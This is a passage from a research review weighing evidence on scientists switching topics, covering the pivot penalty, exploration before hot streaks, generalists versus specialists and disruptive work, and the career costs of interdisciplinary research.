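Other results show that a funded move over a short distance need not hurt a scientist's output. Scientists who won grants for the chosen topics changed direction, and the change lasted. These targeted grants led to at least as many publications as ordinary ones, and in Myers's fullest comparison, winning either kind raised the standing of the journals a scientist published in by about 7%. But Myers suggests that unusually productive scientists may apply for the targeted grants, so the results don't show that moving is harmless for everyone.

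Moving to a new topic is probably harder for people who have invested more in their current one. Only about a fifth of Myers's applicants for targeted grants were new investigators, and even they were usually past their doctorates. A student has no laboratory to refit, no team to retrain, and less knowledge that would lose its value. Students may therefore find it easier to move than those applicants did, even though the pivot penalty seems to apply to young authors too.

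### Objections to the pivot penalty

The Unjournal, which arranges public evaluations of research, published one anonymous evaluator's assessment of the 2024 version. Kao and Reinstein (2025) report in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that the evaluator praised the study's data and broad relevance. The evaluator also raised four concerns: the study included too little about the benefits of pivoting, the rewards for a pivot might come late, journals' preferences might have changed over time, and the study measured distance between journals instead of fields.

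Hill and colleagues don't seem to have replied to the evaluation, but their study includes checks that address some of it. They repeated the analysis using 154 fields instead of 40,225 journals. Far fewer papers counted as large pivots, because moves within a field no longer registered, but the penalty remained. They also found similar penalties when they counted citations over two, five and ten years. If pivots have a delayed benefit, it must usually take more than a decade to appear, or it must come from later papers.

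Changing journal preferences are harder to rule out. Editors could have become less willing to publish work by outsiders, which would have increased the penalty even if that work was as good as ever. But this is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the penalty has also grown for patents in most kinds of technology, where journal editors play no role.

The most serious objection for a person choosing a topic is that the score of the paper that marks the move leaves out some benefits of moving. The scientist may learn a useful method or find that the new topic suits them better. The checks don't address this objection.

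Others accept that the penalty exists but blame the way science rewards people. An opinion piece in Undark (2025) argues that scientific institutions punish people for wandering into new areas. A *Nature* editorial holds that science should encourage and celebrate such exploration, according to Academica's summary, *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*. Better incentives could make moving less risky for a career, but newcomers would still lack knowledge of the field.

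Dashun Wang, who led the study with Jones, told Physics World that researchers should still change direction, but strategically. He recommends anchoring new work in the conventions of either the old field or the new one. He also wants institutions to offer protected time and pair newcomers with established scholars. The advice is sensible, but the study's results give it only limited support, since conventionality and new collaborators explained little of the penalty.

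### Does the loss fade?

Wang described changing direction as costly "at least initially". The study doesn't show how long the cost lasts, because it scores papers by their distance from recent work and doesn't follow scientists as they settle into a new topic.

Suppose a scientist has written three papers in the last three years, all citing the same set of journals, and then moves to a topic with entirely different journals. If every paper has the same number of references and each set of journals counts as a single journal, her first four papers on the new topic have pivot sizes of 1, 0.68, 0.45 and 0.29. The score falls because her record now includes the new journals, whether or not she has become good at the topic.

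Her hit rate may not recover as quickly. Many papers with small pivots come from people who have worked on their topics for years, and her fourth paper may not be as good as theirs. Hill and colleagues also measured pivots against authors' entire earlier records, and the penalty remained. By that measure, a scientist with 30 papers on an old topic and 10 on a new one would still score 0.68 on the next paper about the new topic. But someone who has just changed topics can get the same score, so this check can't separate a lasting loss from a brief one.

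How long the loss lasts can decide whether a move is worthwhile. Imagine a scientist who expects to write 20 more papers. On her current topic, each has a 5% chance of being a hit, so she can expect one hit. A new topic would give her a 7% chance once she has learned it, but only 3% until then. If she needs four papers to learn it, she can expect 1.24 hits. If she needs twelve, she can expect 0.92 and should stay where she is. The two choices are equal at ten papers.

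Settling this would require following scientists through their first several papers on a new topic and comparing them with similar scientists who stayed. The comparison would also have to account for the distance of each move, since someone who makes frequent short moves may never face the large penalties that come with the longest ones.

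## Which patterns of switching go with better research?

The pivot penalty applies to single papers. Over a career, scientists differ in how often they switch topics, how far they usually move, and whether they explore before or after a period of focus. These differences help explain why studies disagree about whether switching helps.

### How often scientists switch

*Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (Zeng, Shen and colleagues, 2019) identified physicists' topics by clustering papers that share references, a method Liu and colleagues later adopted. Each cluster of at least three papers counted as a topic. Papers in the same cluster tended to have the same subject codes, which suggests that the clusters are real topics.

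The main analysis covers 3,420 physicists with at least 50 papers in the journals of the American Physical Society. They typically worked on about four topics, and half of them wrote more than 70% of their papers on just three. Zeng and colleagues calculated the switching probability, the chance that a physicist's next paper is on a different topic from the last one. On average, it rose until about the 20th year of a career and then fell.

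The most productive 10% of physicists switched less than average in their first 12 years and more than average afterward. The 10% with the most citations per paper switched less than average at every stage.

Switching topics may go with higher productivity late in a career because a senior physicist with many students can run several projects at once. A beginner who moves back and forth between topics has to do most of the work alone. Zeng and colleagues suggest that frequent switchers are cited less because they look less like leaders in any one field.

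The switching probability depends heavily on the order of a person's papers. Three papers on one topic followed by three on another contain one switch in five steps, while alternating the same six papers gives five. Over the last century, the number of topics per physicist stayed about the same, but switching became more common because physicists increasingly worked on several topics at once instead of one after another. The result on early switching is therefore mainly a warning about working on several topics at once. It applies much less to a student who tries one topic for two years, leaves it for good and settles on another.

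### How far they move

Yang and colleagues split physicists at the midpoint of exploration propensity (how often a paper enters an area absent from the author's previous five papers) and again at the midpoint of exploration distance (how far the new topics are from the old ones). They call people who make frequent, short moves "conservative adventurers" ("cautious explorers" in an earlier version of the paper, *Cautious explorers generate more future academic impact*, 2023). This combination is uncommon because people who move often usually also move far.

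Yang and colleagues measured these habits up to a cutoff, such as the fourth year of a career, and then counted citations to the papers each physicist published afterward. The groups differed from the start in citations, output, starting year and first research area. To make them comparable, Yang and colleagues gave extra weight to physicists whose background made them unlikely members of their group. The table shows the results for the four-year cutoff.

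| Early habit | Approximate share of physicists | Citations per later paper, compared with rare, long moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent, short moves | 14% | 19% more |
| Rare, short moves | 36% | 10% more |
| Frequent, long moves | 36% | 9% more |
| Rare, long moves | 14% | – |

The 95% interval for the 19% figure is 13% to 25%. The conservative adventurers had about 10% more citations per later paper than everyone else as a group.

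The 19% figure is the most favorable available because it compares the best group with the worst and the gap was smaller at every other cutoff from 2 to 15 years. The comparison with people who made rare, short moves is more relevant to a student deciding whether to stay put. The estimates imply that conservative adventurers had about 8% more citations than those people at the four-year cutoff and 4% more at the ten-year cutoff.

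At the ten-year cutoff, the frequency and distance of physicists' switches together account for only about 4% of the variation in their later citations. A model that also includes earlier citations, output, starting year and first area accounts for 29%.

The physics data include only papers in the American Physical Society's journals and citations between them, so even the "long" moves are mostly within physics. A physicist who left for biology would seem to have stopped publishing. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in chemistry and biomedicine, where the data include citations from other journals.

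Frequent moves may be more valuable for someone who needs one outstanding paper. Yang and colleagues' estimates imply that biomedical scientists who write only exploratory papers in their first ten years get about 9% more citations for their typical later paper than those who write none, and 57% more for their most-cited one. Making the longest possible moves rather than the shortest is associated with 16% fewer citations for the typical later paper and 7% fewer for the most-cited one. However, these estimates don't adjust for the number of later papers, and scientists who publish more have more chances to write a highly cited one.

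Among chemists who began publishing in this century, frequent moves in the first ten years had no clear benefit, and the disadvantage of long moves was more than twice as large as for chemists who started earlier. These findings are consistent with the growth of the pivot penalty.

### When one study's switcher is another's specialist

Zeng and colleagues found that frequent switchers had fewer citations per paper, while Yang and colleagues found that they had more, once other differences were accounted for. Part of the conflict comes from what each group counted. Imagine three physicists who each write six papers:

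| The six papers | Switches, as Zeng and colleagues count them | Exploratory papers, as Yang and colleagues count them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One core topic, with a new neighboring area added each time | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Three papers on one topic, then three on another | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Two topics in alternation | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The physicist with a core topic never switches by Zeng and colleagues' measure, because the six papers keep citing some of the same sources, but explores with every paper by Yang and colleagues' measure. The physicist who alternates between two topics switches often by the first measure but rarely explores by the second, since both topics soon appear among the previous five papers.

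Both findings can therefore be right. Researchers who extend a core topic into neighboring areas may be cited more, while those who alternate between separate topics may be cited less.

### Does success come first?

Over whole careers, physicists who explored more often had fewer citations per paper. Yang and colleagues tested whether this was because successful scientists see less reason to move:

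1. For each new paper, they calculated how well cited the author's earlier papers were.
2. They checked whether the new paper entered an unfamiliar area. Authors with better-cited records were less likely to do so.
3. They selected physicists whose papers from the first ten years were about equally well cited, and compared how often these physicists had explored with how well cited their later papers were. The negative relationship almost disappeared.

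Frequent explorers did somewhat better than others when the analysis also adjusted for output, starting year and first area. Accounting for the distance of moves raised the estimated benefit of frequent moves by more than half, because many frequent movers also make long moves, which go with fewer citations.

*Off the beaten path*, a study of 734 researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven between 1992 and 2001, found that high-quality scientists were no more likely than others to enter a new field, but moved further when they did. If abler people make the longest moves, a simple comparison will make long moves look better than they are. Yang and colleagues found the opposite among physicists, whose next move tended to be shorter when their earlier papers were well cited. Simple comparisons could therefore overstate or understate the value of long moves, depending on the university or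 field.

According to Yang and colleagues, Yu, Szymanski and Jia (2021) represented each scientist's topics as a list of numbers, measured how much the list changed over time, and found a strong positive correlation between changes of direction and increases in average citations. Comparing scientists with their own earlier records avoids the problem that some people are always better cited than others.

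But it has another problem. Suppose a scientist's papers usually get 20 citations each, and a run of bad luck lowers the average to 10. Her next few papers will probably do better whether or not she changes direction. If disappointing results prompt people to change direction, as Yang and colleagues' test suggests, the recovery will look like a benefit of changing.

It is also unclear whether scientists decide to change direction first and then look for promising opportunities, a question raised in Physics Today's *The impact of switching research fields*. If the opportunity usually comes first, the gain may come from finding it, and someone who changes direction without one shouldn't expect the same improvement. In the same article, Zeng advises researchers to be careful when they switch.

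Yang and colleagues tried to get closer to cause and effect by studying physicists whose habits changed sharply after ten years. They reason that a sharp change is more likely to be deliberate, because most people's habits are fairly stable from one period of a few years to the next.

| Change after ten years | Share of the original group | Citations per paper, compared with the person's own earlier papers | Compared with similar people who didn't change |
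| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From rare, long moves to frequent, short ones | 8.6% | 4.8% more | 34% more |
| From frequent, short moves to rare, long ones | 6.9% | 19% fewer | 26% fewer |

These differences are large, but the test is weaker than the main comparison in one respect, because the new habits and the new citations come from the same later papers. In the main comparison, the habits come first. A physicist who makes a successful discovery after ten years may publish a series of papers applying it to one neighboring area after another. The discovery would then have caused both the short moves and the citations. The groups are also small, probably fewer than 200 people each. Yang and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the habit causes the gain.

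### Exploring first and focusing later

Two scientists can work on the same topics but differ in whether they explore or focus first. Liu and colleagues studied whether this order matters, using the careers of 20,040 scientists. They measured a paper's impact by its citations after ten years. To look for hot streaks, they fitted a model in which a scientist's papers have a typical level of impact most of the time and a higher level during the streak.

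They then calculated topic entropy, which measures how evenly papers are spread over topics, before and during each streak. For comparison, they gave every streak a random starting date and recalculated the entropy, repeating this 1,000 times. Compared with the randomly dated streaks, scientists spread their work over more topics before a real streak and over fewer during it. Both differences were far too large to be due to chance, although with 20,000 careers even a modest difference can be statistically clear.

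A further test counted periods when a scientist's entropy was above their own average as exploration, and periods when it was below as focus. A streak was 19.2% more likely than usual to begin when exploration gave way to focus. If the usual chance were 10%, it would rise to about 12%. The chance was lower than usual for exploration that didn't lead to focus and for focus that didn't follow exploration.

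The 19.2% refers to the chance that a streak starts, not to the number of citations. It also allows for many exceptions. Some scientists had their streak at the very start of their careers, with no earlier papers in which to explore, though they too focused during the streak.

Exploring and then focusing resembles good play in the bandit problem, but this pattern doesn't show that planning a period of exploration will cause a hot streak. Suppose 100 scientists are exploring. Ten find an excellent idea and focus on it, 30 focus because their funding requires it, and 60 keep exploring. If only the ten with an excellent idea have streaks, then 25% of the scientists who focus have streaks and none of those who keep exploring do. Telling the 60 to focus would not help them, because they have nothing excellent to focus on.

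Exploration also may not have produced the ten ideas. A scientist without a good idea may keep switching topics until they have one. Exploration would then come before the streak even if the idea came from something else, such as a new colleague or instrument.

Citations could exaggerate the link between focus and streaks, since papers on the same topic share readers and one famous paper can draw attention to the rest. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues found the same sequence among artists and film directors, whose success they measured by auction prices and audience ratings. The chance of a streak rose by 20.5% for artists and 13.8% for directors. Liu and colleagues also compared people with their own usual behavior, and found that even those who normally stuck to a few topics explored more before a streak. This rules out stable differences between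 people as the explanation, but not the possibility that a lucky find caused both the focus and the success.

### Focus within a period, change between periods

De Rassenfosse and colleagues compared biomedical researchers with themselves across three-year periods and found that papers from more specialized periods received more citations, about 25% more for each standard deviation of specialization. The gain was as large as 75% early in a career and shrank with age, but it never became negative during the 35 years the study covers. Researchers who published fewer papers gained more.

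The same researchers also did better when their topics changed more from one period to the next. The estimates imply that, all else equal, keeping exactly the same mix of topics goes with about a third fewer citations per paper than replacing it completely. De Rassenfosse and colleagues don't interpret this as a causal effect. Researchers probably move toward topics they expect to do well, and the successful researchers in this sample may be especially good at spotting them. Chakraborty and colleagues (2015) also favor focusing within a period and changing between periods.

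The 75% figure may overstate the case for early specialization, because success could produce some of the apparent focus. When a young researcher's project goes well, she often publishes several follow-up papers on the same topic, but when it fails, she may publish a few unrelated papers from side projects. Her focused periods would then have more citations even if focusing did not increase citations. Comparing the same researcher across periods doesn't solve this, because her projects go better in some periods than in others. The main sample also leaves out anyone with fewer than 100 papers, although de Rassenfosse and colleagues found similar results for researchers with 75 to 99 papers and in each of the eight largest fields in the data.

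A three-year period is a better timescale for studying early commitment than the gap between two consecutive papers. A doctoral student who focuses on one problem and then moves to another as a postdoc would fit both findings. These results don't suggest that she should have started with the postdoctoral problem.

### Switching and disruptive work

Long moves look better when the outcome is disruption instead of citations. In *Unraveling topic switching and innovation in science*, Alex J. Yang (2025) examined 1.4 million scientists and 27.6 million papers published between 1950 and 2020. He measured how far scientists move by how little a new paper's references overlap with those in their earlier papers. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report his main result in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, an inventory of 105 studies. Papers were 39% more likely to be disruptive when switching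 was one standard deviation higher. The inventory also lists Singh and colleagues (2024), who studied 1.5 million articles and found that explorers' work was more disruptive than that of scientists who kept to familiar topics.

Some of this link may come from how the index works. Suppose a physicist brings a method into biology and cites the physics papers that developed it. Biologists who use the method may cite her paper but not the physics papers, which they haven't read. Her paper then scores as disruptive, although it has not replaced anything in physics. When a biologist stays within biology, later papers that cite his work are likely to cite its sources too, which lowers its score.

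If the link is real, scientists who want to change a field should move differently from those who want steady citations. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their advice to make frequent, short moves may not suit someone aiming for a major prize, since such prizes often reward a single radical departure.

Alex J. Yang also found that switching has declined since 1950, while Zeng and colleagues found that it has increased, probably because the first study measured how far scientists moved and the second measured how often. Yang and colleagues compared physicists who started in the late 1980s, early 1990s and late 1990s, and found that the later groups explored about as often but moved shorter distances. Scientists may now go back and forth between topics more than they used to, but between topics that are closer together.

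### What the studies agree on

The most consistent finding is that scientists do better when they concentrate on a few topics at a time. It appears in Zeng and colleagues' results on early careers, in de Rassenfosse and colleagues' analysis of three-year periods, and in the focus that accompanies hot streaks. But staying with the same topics indefinitely is not the best pattern in these studies. Hot streaks tend to follow exploration, biomedical researchers' citations rose when their topics changed between periods, and the physicists with the best-cited later papers kept adding neighboring areas. Mattsson and Shibayama also found that staying too long on a first topic goes with less novel work.

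None of this evidence comes from an experiment, and much of it may reflect scientists focusing after an unexpected success rather than succeeding because they focused. The studies support taking one topic seriously for a few years and then being willing to change, but they don't establish how many years.

Studies agree less about distance. Yang and colleagues' results favor short moves, as does the pivot penalty. *Science Utopia?* (2026), a simulation in which language models play the researchers, also found that cautious exploration balanced novelty with career rewards. Populations made up mostly of cautious explorers ended with 8.5 more active research directions than populations made up mostly of researchers who stuck to familiar topics. The simulation is weak evidence about real careers, since the models may be repeating advice they learned from human writing. But de Rassenfosse and colleagues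 found that larger changes between periods went with more citations, and *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) found that scientists' impact during the deep learning revolution kept rising as their work overlapped less with their earlier work.

Some of this disagreement may arise because the studies measure change over different lengths of time. A researcher who studies how one protein folds might next study how it misfolds, then the disease that results, and then drugs for that disease. Each paper is close to the last, so her exploration distance stays low. But if the sequence takes six years, de Rassenfosse and colleagues would record a large change between periods. A scientist can therefore move far from her first topic in small steps, using what she learned from each step in the next.

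## Do generalists and interdisciplinary scientists do better work?

A generalist enters many fields over a career, while an interdisciplinary scientist combines fields within a single paper. Studies often treat the two as the same, but the outcomes differ. Generalists tend to write fewer but more disruptive papers. Papers that combine fields tend to be cited more but to be less disruptive. Scientists who start out extremely interdisciplinary tend to stop publishing sooner.

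### Generalists and disruptive work

The largest study of generalists is *The Longevity of Innovation*, which covers 49 million papers by 3 million scientists between 1900 and 2020. Its exponent β describes how fast a scientist enters new fields as they publish more papers. Herbert Simon, who worked in psychology, economics, computer science and philosophy, has a β of 0.72. The physicist Giovanni Abbiendi, a specialist, has a β of 0.23. If each had started in one field and followed the curve for his β exactly, Simon would have worked in about 28 fields after 100 papers and Abbiendi in about three.

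Lin and colleagues sorted 87,419 scientists into four groups by β and calculated the share of their papers that were among the 5% most disruptive at each career age. This share fell with age in every group, but it was always higher in the group with the highest β than in the group with the lowest. Generalists late in their careers did about as well as specialists at the start of theirs. All these scientists had careers of at least 40 years, so the comparison leaves out generalists who quit early.

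Lin and colleagues think generalists stay original because they keep replacing the ideas their work rests on. To test this, they found the reference each scientist cited most often and noted which stage of the scientist's career it dated from. Specialists were more likely to rely on a work from their early years, and generalists on a newer one. This fits the explanation, but a chemist who moves into economics has to start citing economists, so some of the difference follows from the definition of a generalist.

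Generalists also wrote more of their papers alone, and small teams and independent researchers tend to score higher on the disruption index. Part of the generalists' advantage may therefore come from working alone rather than from their breadth. The index also tends to favor people who bring a method into a new field.

The same study compared 87,840 scientists with their advisors and found that they tended to have similar values of β. The resemblance was weaker for students who joined an advisor later in the advisor's career. Lin and colleagues conclude that mentors pass on a style of research, though students who like to work across many topics may also choose advisors who do. Over the 20th century, generalists became a smaller share of new scientists in all ten disciplines examined, especially in the natural sciences.

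Generalists published fewer papers a year than specialists at every stage of their careers. Some of this gap could come from how β is calculated. Suppose a scientist enters ten fields in her first 20 papers and never enters another. Her β is about 0.77 at her 20th paper and 0.5 at her 100th. A prolific scientist who runs out of new fields will then look more specialized than a less prolific one who explored just as much at the start.

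### Why papers that cite more fields are less disruptive

Lin and colleagues found that the more fields a paper's references covered, the less likely the paper was to be among the most disruptive. This is the opposite of what we would expect if generalists' originality came from combining knowledge from more fields, which is a common explanation.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?*, found a similar pattern in 49 million works published between 1960 and 2024. Papers with unusual combinations of references tended to be less disruptive. This held for large and small teams and across fields and decades. They argue that breakthroughs usually replace a leading idea within a field rather than combine ideas from several fields. For example, Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA cited a rival model published by Pauling and Corey the same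 year and made it obsolete. The DNA paper's disruption score is 0.96, close to the maximum. The 2001 paper on the draft human genome, which extended existing knowledge on a huge scale, scored slightly below zero.

Li and colleagues also asked a panel of scientists to name landmark breakthroughs. Nearly all of the ten that the panel agreed on most strongly displaced a dominant idea in their own field. In the publication data, disruptive papers tended to be on the same topic as their most-cited reference, as this account would predict.

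They also compared the preprint and published versions of 3,382 papers. The published versions tended to have more references from other fields and lower disruption scores. Differences between authors can't explain the change, since both versions are of the same paper, but the way the index is calculated might. In the earlier example, 30 later papers cited only the work, 10 cited both the work and its sources, and 60 cited only the sources, which gave a score of 0.2. Suppose a reviewer asks for one more reference, which is also cited by 5 of the 30 papers and by 40 papers not previously counted that don't cite the work. The score drops to (25 − 15)/140, or 0.07, although the idea in the work hasn't changed.

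The findings about people and papers are compatible. A scientist who moves into a new field and writes a focused paper on one of its central problems would count as a generalist, but the paper would still have a narrow reference list.

### Why interdisciplinary scientists publish less

Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2017), in *Prominent but Less Productive*, studied almost 900 scientists at US research centers and their 32,000 papers. They scored each paper by the fields it cites:

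score = 1 − Σ sᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of references in fields i and j, and sᵢⱼ is the similarity of those fields, based on how often papers cite them together. The similarity of a field to itself is 1. A paper that splits its references evenly between two fields scores 0.1 if their similarity is 0.8, and 0.45 if it is 0.1. Combining chemical engineering with anthropology therefore raises the score much more than combining it with civil engineering.

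In a draft of the study (Leahey, Beckman and Stanko, 2015), a scientist at the 80th percentile of this interdisciplinarity score publishes 24 papers and receives 297 citations, compared with 26 papers and 253 citations at the 20th percentile. These citation figures don't account for the citations lost by writing fewer papers. Including that loss makes the overall effect on citations slightly negative, so interdisciplinary work seems to bring more citations per paper but not more over a whole career.

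The pattern also holds when Leahey and colleagues compare each scientist's work with the same scientist's other work. Scientists published less in years when their work was more interdisciplinary, and their more interdisciplinary papers received more citations than their others. Stable differences in talent can't explain this, but differences in ambition between projects might, since a scientist's most ambitious project may take longer and draw on more fields.

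The draft offers several clues about why output falls:

- Scientists who cited a larger number of fields published more, not less. The loss appeared only when the measure took account of how dissimilar the fields were.
- Scientists who published in several disciplines without mixing them inside a paper also published more.
- Working repeatedly with the same people reduced the loss.
- In a survey covering 68 papers, teams on more interdisciplinary projects reported less clear communication, although the differences could be due to chance.

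The delay in interdisciplinary work probably arises while people learn the material and coordinate with colleagues from other disciplines. It was small or absent in fields where most people already do such work. Journals don't seem to be the main obstacle. Leahey and colleagues looked at 711 papers in two journals and found no link between how interdisciplinary a paper was and how long its review took. They also traced working papers that 63 of the scientists had posted online, and the ones later published were, if anything, more interdisciplinary than the rest.

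Citations also varied more for interdisciplinary papers. Among 647 scientists with enough papers to compare, the standard deviation of citations averaged 30.4 for their more interdisciplinary papers and 24.2 for the rest. Leahey and colleagues describe such work as high-risk and high-reward, but Li and colleagues point out that outcomes with a higher average usually vary more.

A larger study, *Slow convergence* (Berkes, Marion and colleagues, 2024), found no extra risk of failure. It analyzed more than two million biomedical papers and measured the share of each paper's references that fell outside its main discipline. A paper counted as a flop if it received 11 or fewer citations, which put it in the bottom quarter. Among papers by the same author, those with a share one standard deviation higher were 2.4 percentage points less likely to flop. About two-thirds of this difference came from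 the contrast between papers with no outside references and all the others. Some papers with no outside references may be short reports that few people would cite anyway.

### Why other studies favor specialists

Some studies find that specialists publish more and are cited more. According to Alnor's review, a 2007 study by Erin Leahey found that specialized sociologists published and earned more. In a 2020 study of Australian professors of physics, chemistry and biology, Jamali and colleagues found that those who worked across more fields published less and had fewer citations.

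Part of the conflict comes from how researchers count breadth. *Specialization vs diversification in research activities* (2018) reports that the number of fields Italian academics cover is highly correlated with how much they publish. Leahey's 2007 measure instead divides the number of different keywords on a sociologist's papers by the number of papers, and one of Jamali and colleagues' four measures does the same with fields. The choice can reverse the result, as two imaginary scientists with the same habits show:

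| | First scientist | Second scientist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers | 9 | 36 |
| Fields | 3 | 6 |
| Fields per paper | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| β | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose one scientist has published four times as many papers as another and worked in twice as many fields, and that neither is unusually broad for their output. Comparing the number of fields would suggest that broader scientists publish more, while comparing fields per paper, which is half as high for the more prolific scientist, would suggest that more specialized scientists do.

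This arithmetic may not explain all of Jamali and colleagues' result, because they also used measures that depend less on output, such as the share of a professor's papers outside their most common field. The studies also measure different kinds of breadth. A sociologist who writes about both schools and prisons is broad by the 2007 measure, but may cite only sociology and so score low on the later one.

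In *Diversification versus specialization in scientific research*, Abramo, D'Angelo and Di Costa (2019) compared each professor's papers in their core field, where they published most, with the same professor's papers in other fields. The study covered papers that 17,698 Italian science professors published from 2004 to 2008. The researchers counted citations up to the end of 2015, adjusted for field and year. For 61.4% of professors, the most-cited paper was in their core field, an advantage for specialization that Abramo and colleagues call "remarkable".

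However, the core field has more papers by definition, so it has more chances to contain the best one. Professors had a median of 8 papers in their core field and a median of 4 outside it. Someone with 8 and 4 would have their most-cited paper in the core field two-thirds of the time even if the two kinds of paper were equally good. The 61.4% figure is therefore weak evidence for specializing, and might even be consistent with papers outside the core field being slightly better.

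Comparing median papers is fairer, because publishing more papers doesn't in itself raise the median. On this measure, only 51.1% of professors did better in their core field, ranging from 57.1% in chemistry to 46.1% in industrial and information engineering. The overall difference was statistically significant but too small to guide the choice of a topic.

These results can be reconciled with the pivot penalty because a paper outside a professor's core field isn't always a pivot. The professor may have published in that second field for twenty years.

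### How journals and funders treat broad work

Studies of published papers can't show whether journals reject interdisciplinary work. If journals accept only the best of it, the published examples will look unusually good. *Evaluating interdisciplinary research* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025) avoids much of this problem by using records of 128,950 manuscripts, including rejected ones, submitted to 62 Institute of Physics journals between 2018 and 2022.

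They measured breadth in two ways, from the title and abstract and from the references. The table shows what was associated with an increase of one standard deviation in each measure.

| | Change in chance of acceptance | Change in chance that a reviewer recommends acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broader topic | −1.2 points | −0.4 points |
| Broader references | +0.9 points | +0.7 points |

These changes are small compared with the overall acceptance rate of a little over half. A broad topic did not lower a manuscript's chance of acceptance when its references were broad too. Journals that the publisher classed as interdisciplinary, or listed under several subjects, favored both kinds of breadth.

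Xiang and colleagues suggest that a paper with a wide topic must draw on equally wide knowledge to be convincing. They also suggest that editors may send such papers to reviewers from several disciplines, each of whom expects familiar work in the references. In that case, authors could improve their chances of acceptance just by citing more widely. The data don't show whether broader references make a paper better, and they omit many rejected manuscripts that were never published elsewhere.

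The two measures help explain why earlier studies disagreed. Studies that use the disciplines authors name for their work tend to find penalties, while those that use references or authors' past publications tend to find higher impact. But papers with broader references tend to be cited more and to be less disruptive.

Grant committees may be less welcoming to interdisciplinary work than journals are. Bromham and colleagues, cited by Xiang and colleagues, found that more interdisciplinary proposals were less likely to win funding. Seeber and colleagues found that this disadvantage was larger when panels from a single discipline made the decision. Committees judge proposals before there are any results, so they may rely more on whether the applicants look like experts in a recognized field.

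According to research that Berkes and colleagues summarize, interdisciplinary researchers have less impact at the start of their careers but later win more grants and more money. This doesn't contradict the results on proposals, which compare applications rather than careers. But only researchers who stay in science long enough can win grants late in their careers, and secure funding may allow them to work across disciplines.

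### Jobs, pay and staying in research

Starting out broad seems to carry more risk than becoming broad later. Berkes and colleagues followed 154,021 people who earned biomedical doctorates between 1970 and 2013. They scored each person by how interdisciplinary their papers were around the time of the dissertation, and counted a career as over after five years without a publication. Half of the most interdisciplinary 1% had stopped publishing within about eight years, while it took more than 20 years for half of those with moderate scores to stop.

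The contrast is large, but it concerns an extreme group of about 1,500 people and doesn't imply that a student who does some work in a second discipline faces the same odds. The ranking may also favor students with few early papers, because Berkes and colleagues used the median score of each student's early papers. A student with one paper is much more likely to get an extreme score by chance than a student with six. If students with one paper are also more likely to leave research, the top 1% will have short careers even if breadth does no harm. Some of those who stopped publishing may have left for good jobs in industry.

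Still, Berkes and colleagues report similar evidence from earlier studies, which found that new researchers who span disciplines did no better than others, and possibly worse, in job placement and earnings. Universities hire and promote mostly through departments, and a department may doubt that a candidate who has done only part of their work in its field can teach its courses or win grants. In sociology, specialists earned more in Leahey's 2007 study, but Alnor notes that they had worse promotion prospects in a 2010 study by Leahey and colleagues.

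In the biomedical data, scientists who began as the most interdisciplinary also became less so over time, while those who began within one discipline broadened. Berkes and colleagues suggest that the first group may have been responding to career difficulties. Chance could explain part of the change in both groups, because people with extreme early scores for interdisciplinarity will usually have less extreme ones later.

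Narrowing to one discipline may also hurt a scientist's work. Papers that cited nothing outside their main discipline were more likely to flop than the same scientist's other papers, by 16.5 percentage points for scientists who started out relatively disciplinary and 21 points for those who started out relatively interdisciplinary. A student trained in two fields may therefore lose some of the advantage of that training by keeping to one of them to look more employable.

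## How do the field's pace and the research team change the answer?

Specialists may do better in some fields than in others, and a scientist who lacks breadth or depth may be able to get it from colleagues. Most of the evidence so far does not account for either possibility, because it averages over fast and slow fields and leaves out collaboration.

### Why pace could matter either way

Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili (2019), in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, argue that specialists gain most when a field moves fast. New ideas usually combine existing ones. In a slow field, specialists gradually use up the good combinations, while generalists can bring in ideas from elsewhere without falling far behind. In a fast field, specialists have time to absorb new results and can see where they fit, but generalists have to keep up with several fields at once.

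This argument assumes that old knowledge stays useful. A specialist might know 100 results in one subfield, while a generalist knows 50 there and 50 in another. When new results in the first subfield build on old ones, the specialist has twice as many old results to combine them with. But if a new method makes 80% of that subfield's old results useless, the specialist is left with 20 useful results and the generalist with 60.

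Long practice can also make a better method harder to see. Teodoridis and colleagues describe a 1942 experiment in which the psychologist Abraham Luchins gave people five problems with the same kind of solution. He then gave them problems that they could solve the same way or by a much simpler method. None of them found the simpler method, compared with over 60% of a group he had warned to be careful.

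### Hidden mathematics

Comparing fast fields with slow ones is hard because good work speeds up a field. But the collapse of the Soviet Union sped up some parts of mathematics for reasons that had nothing to do with mathematicians elsewhere.

Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, describe how Soviet mathematics developed apart from the West after the Soviet Union was founded in 1922. The isolation deepened in 1936, when a political campaign accused the mathematician Nikolai Luzin of saving his main results for foreign journals, and his colleagues began to publish almost entirely in Russian. The authorities also opened letters and restricted travel. Soviet mathematicians became very strong in some areas and weak in others. In the late 1980s, they published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but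 only 0.06 in statistics.

Around 1990, contact between Soviet and American mathematicians suddenly became easy. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when a Soviet visitor told him that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. Some Soviet work was already available in English, because American organizations had been translating Soviet journals since 1949. Yet American citations to old Soviet papers rose by 40% relative to their earlier trend, so many Americans had evidently not been reading them.

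### How specialists and generalists fared

Teodoridis and colleagues used a ranking of 33 subfields of pure mathematics by how much Soviet mathematicians had contributed to them. They then followed 6,358 non-Soviet mathematicians who had each published at least four papers in the 1980s. They measured breadth as

breadth = 1 − √(Σ sₖ²)

where sₖ is the share of a person's 1980s papers in subfield k. Someone with ten papers in one subfield scores 0, and someone with five in each of two scores 0.29. Specialists are those who score 0, generalists are those above 0.290, and the study leaves out everyone in between. A "generalist" here may therefore work in just two branches of pure mathematics, and would look like a specialist in a study that compares physics with economics.

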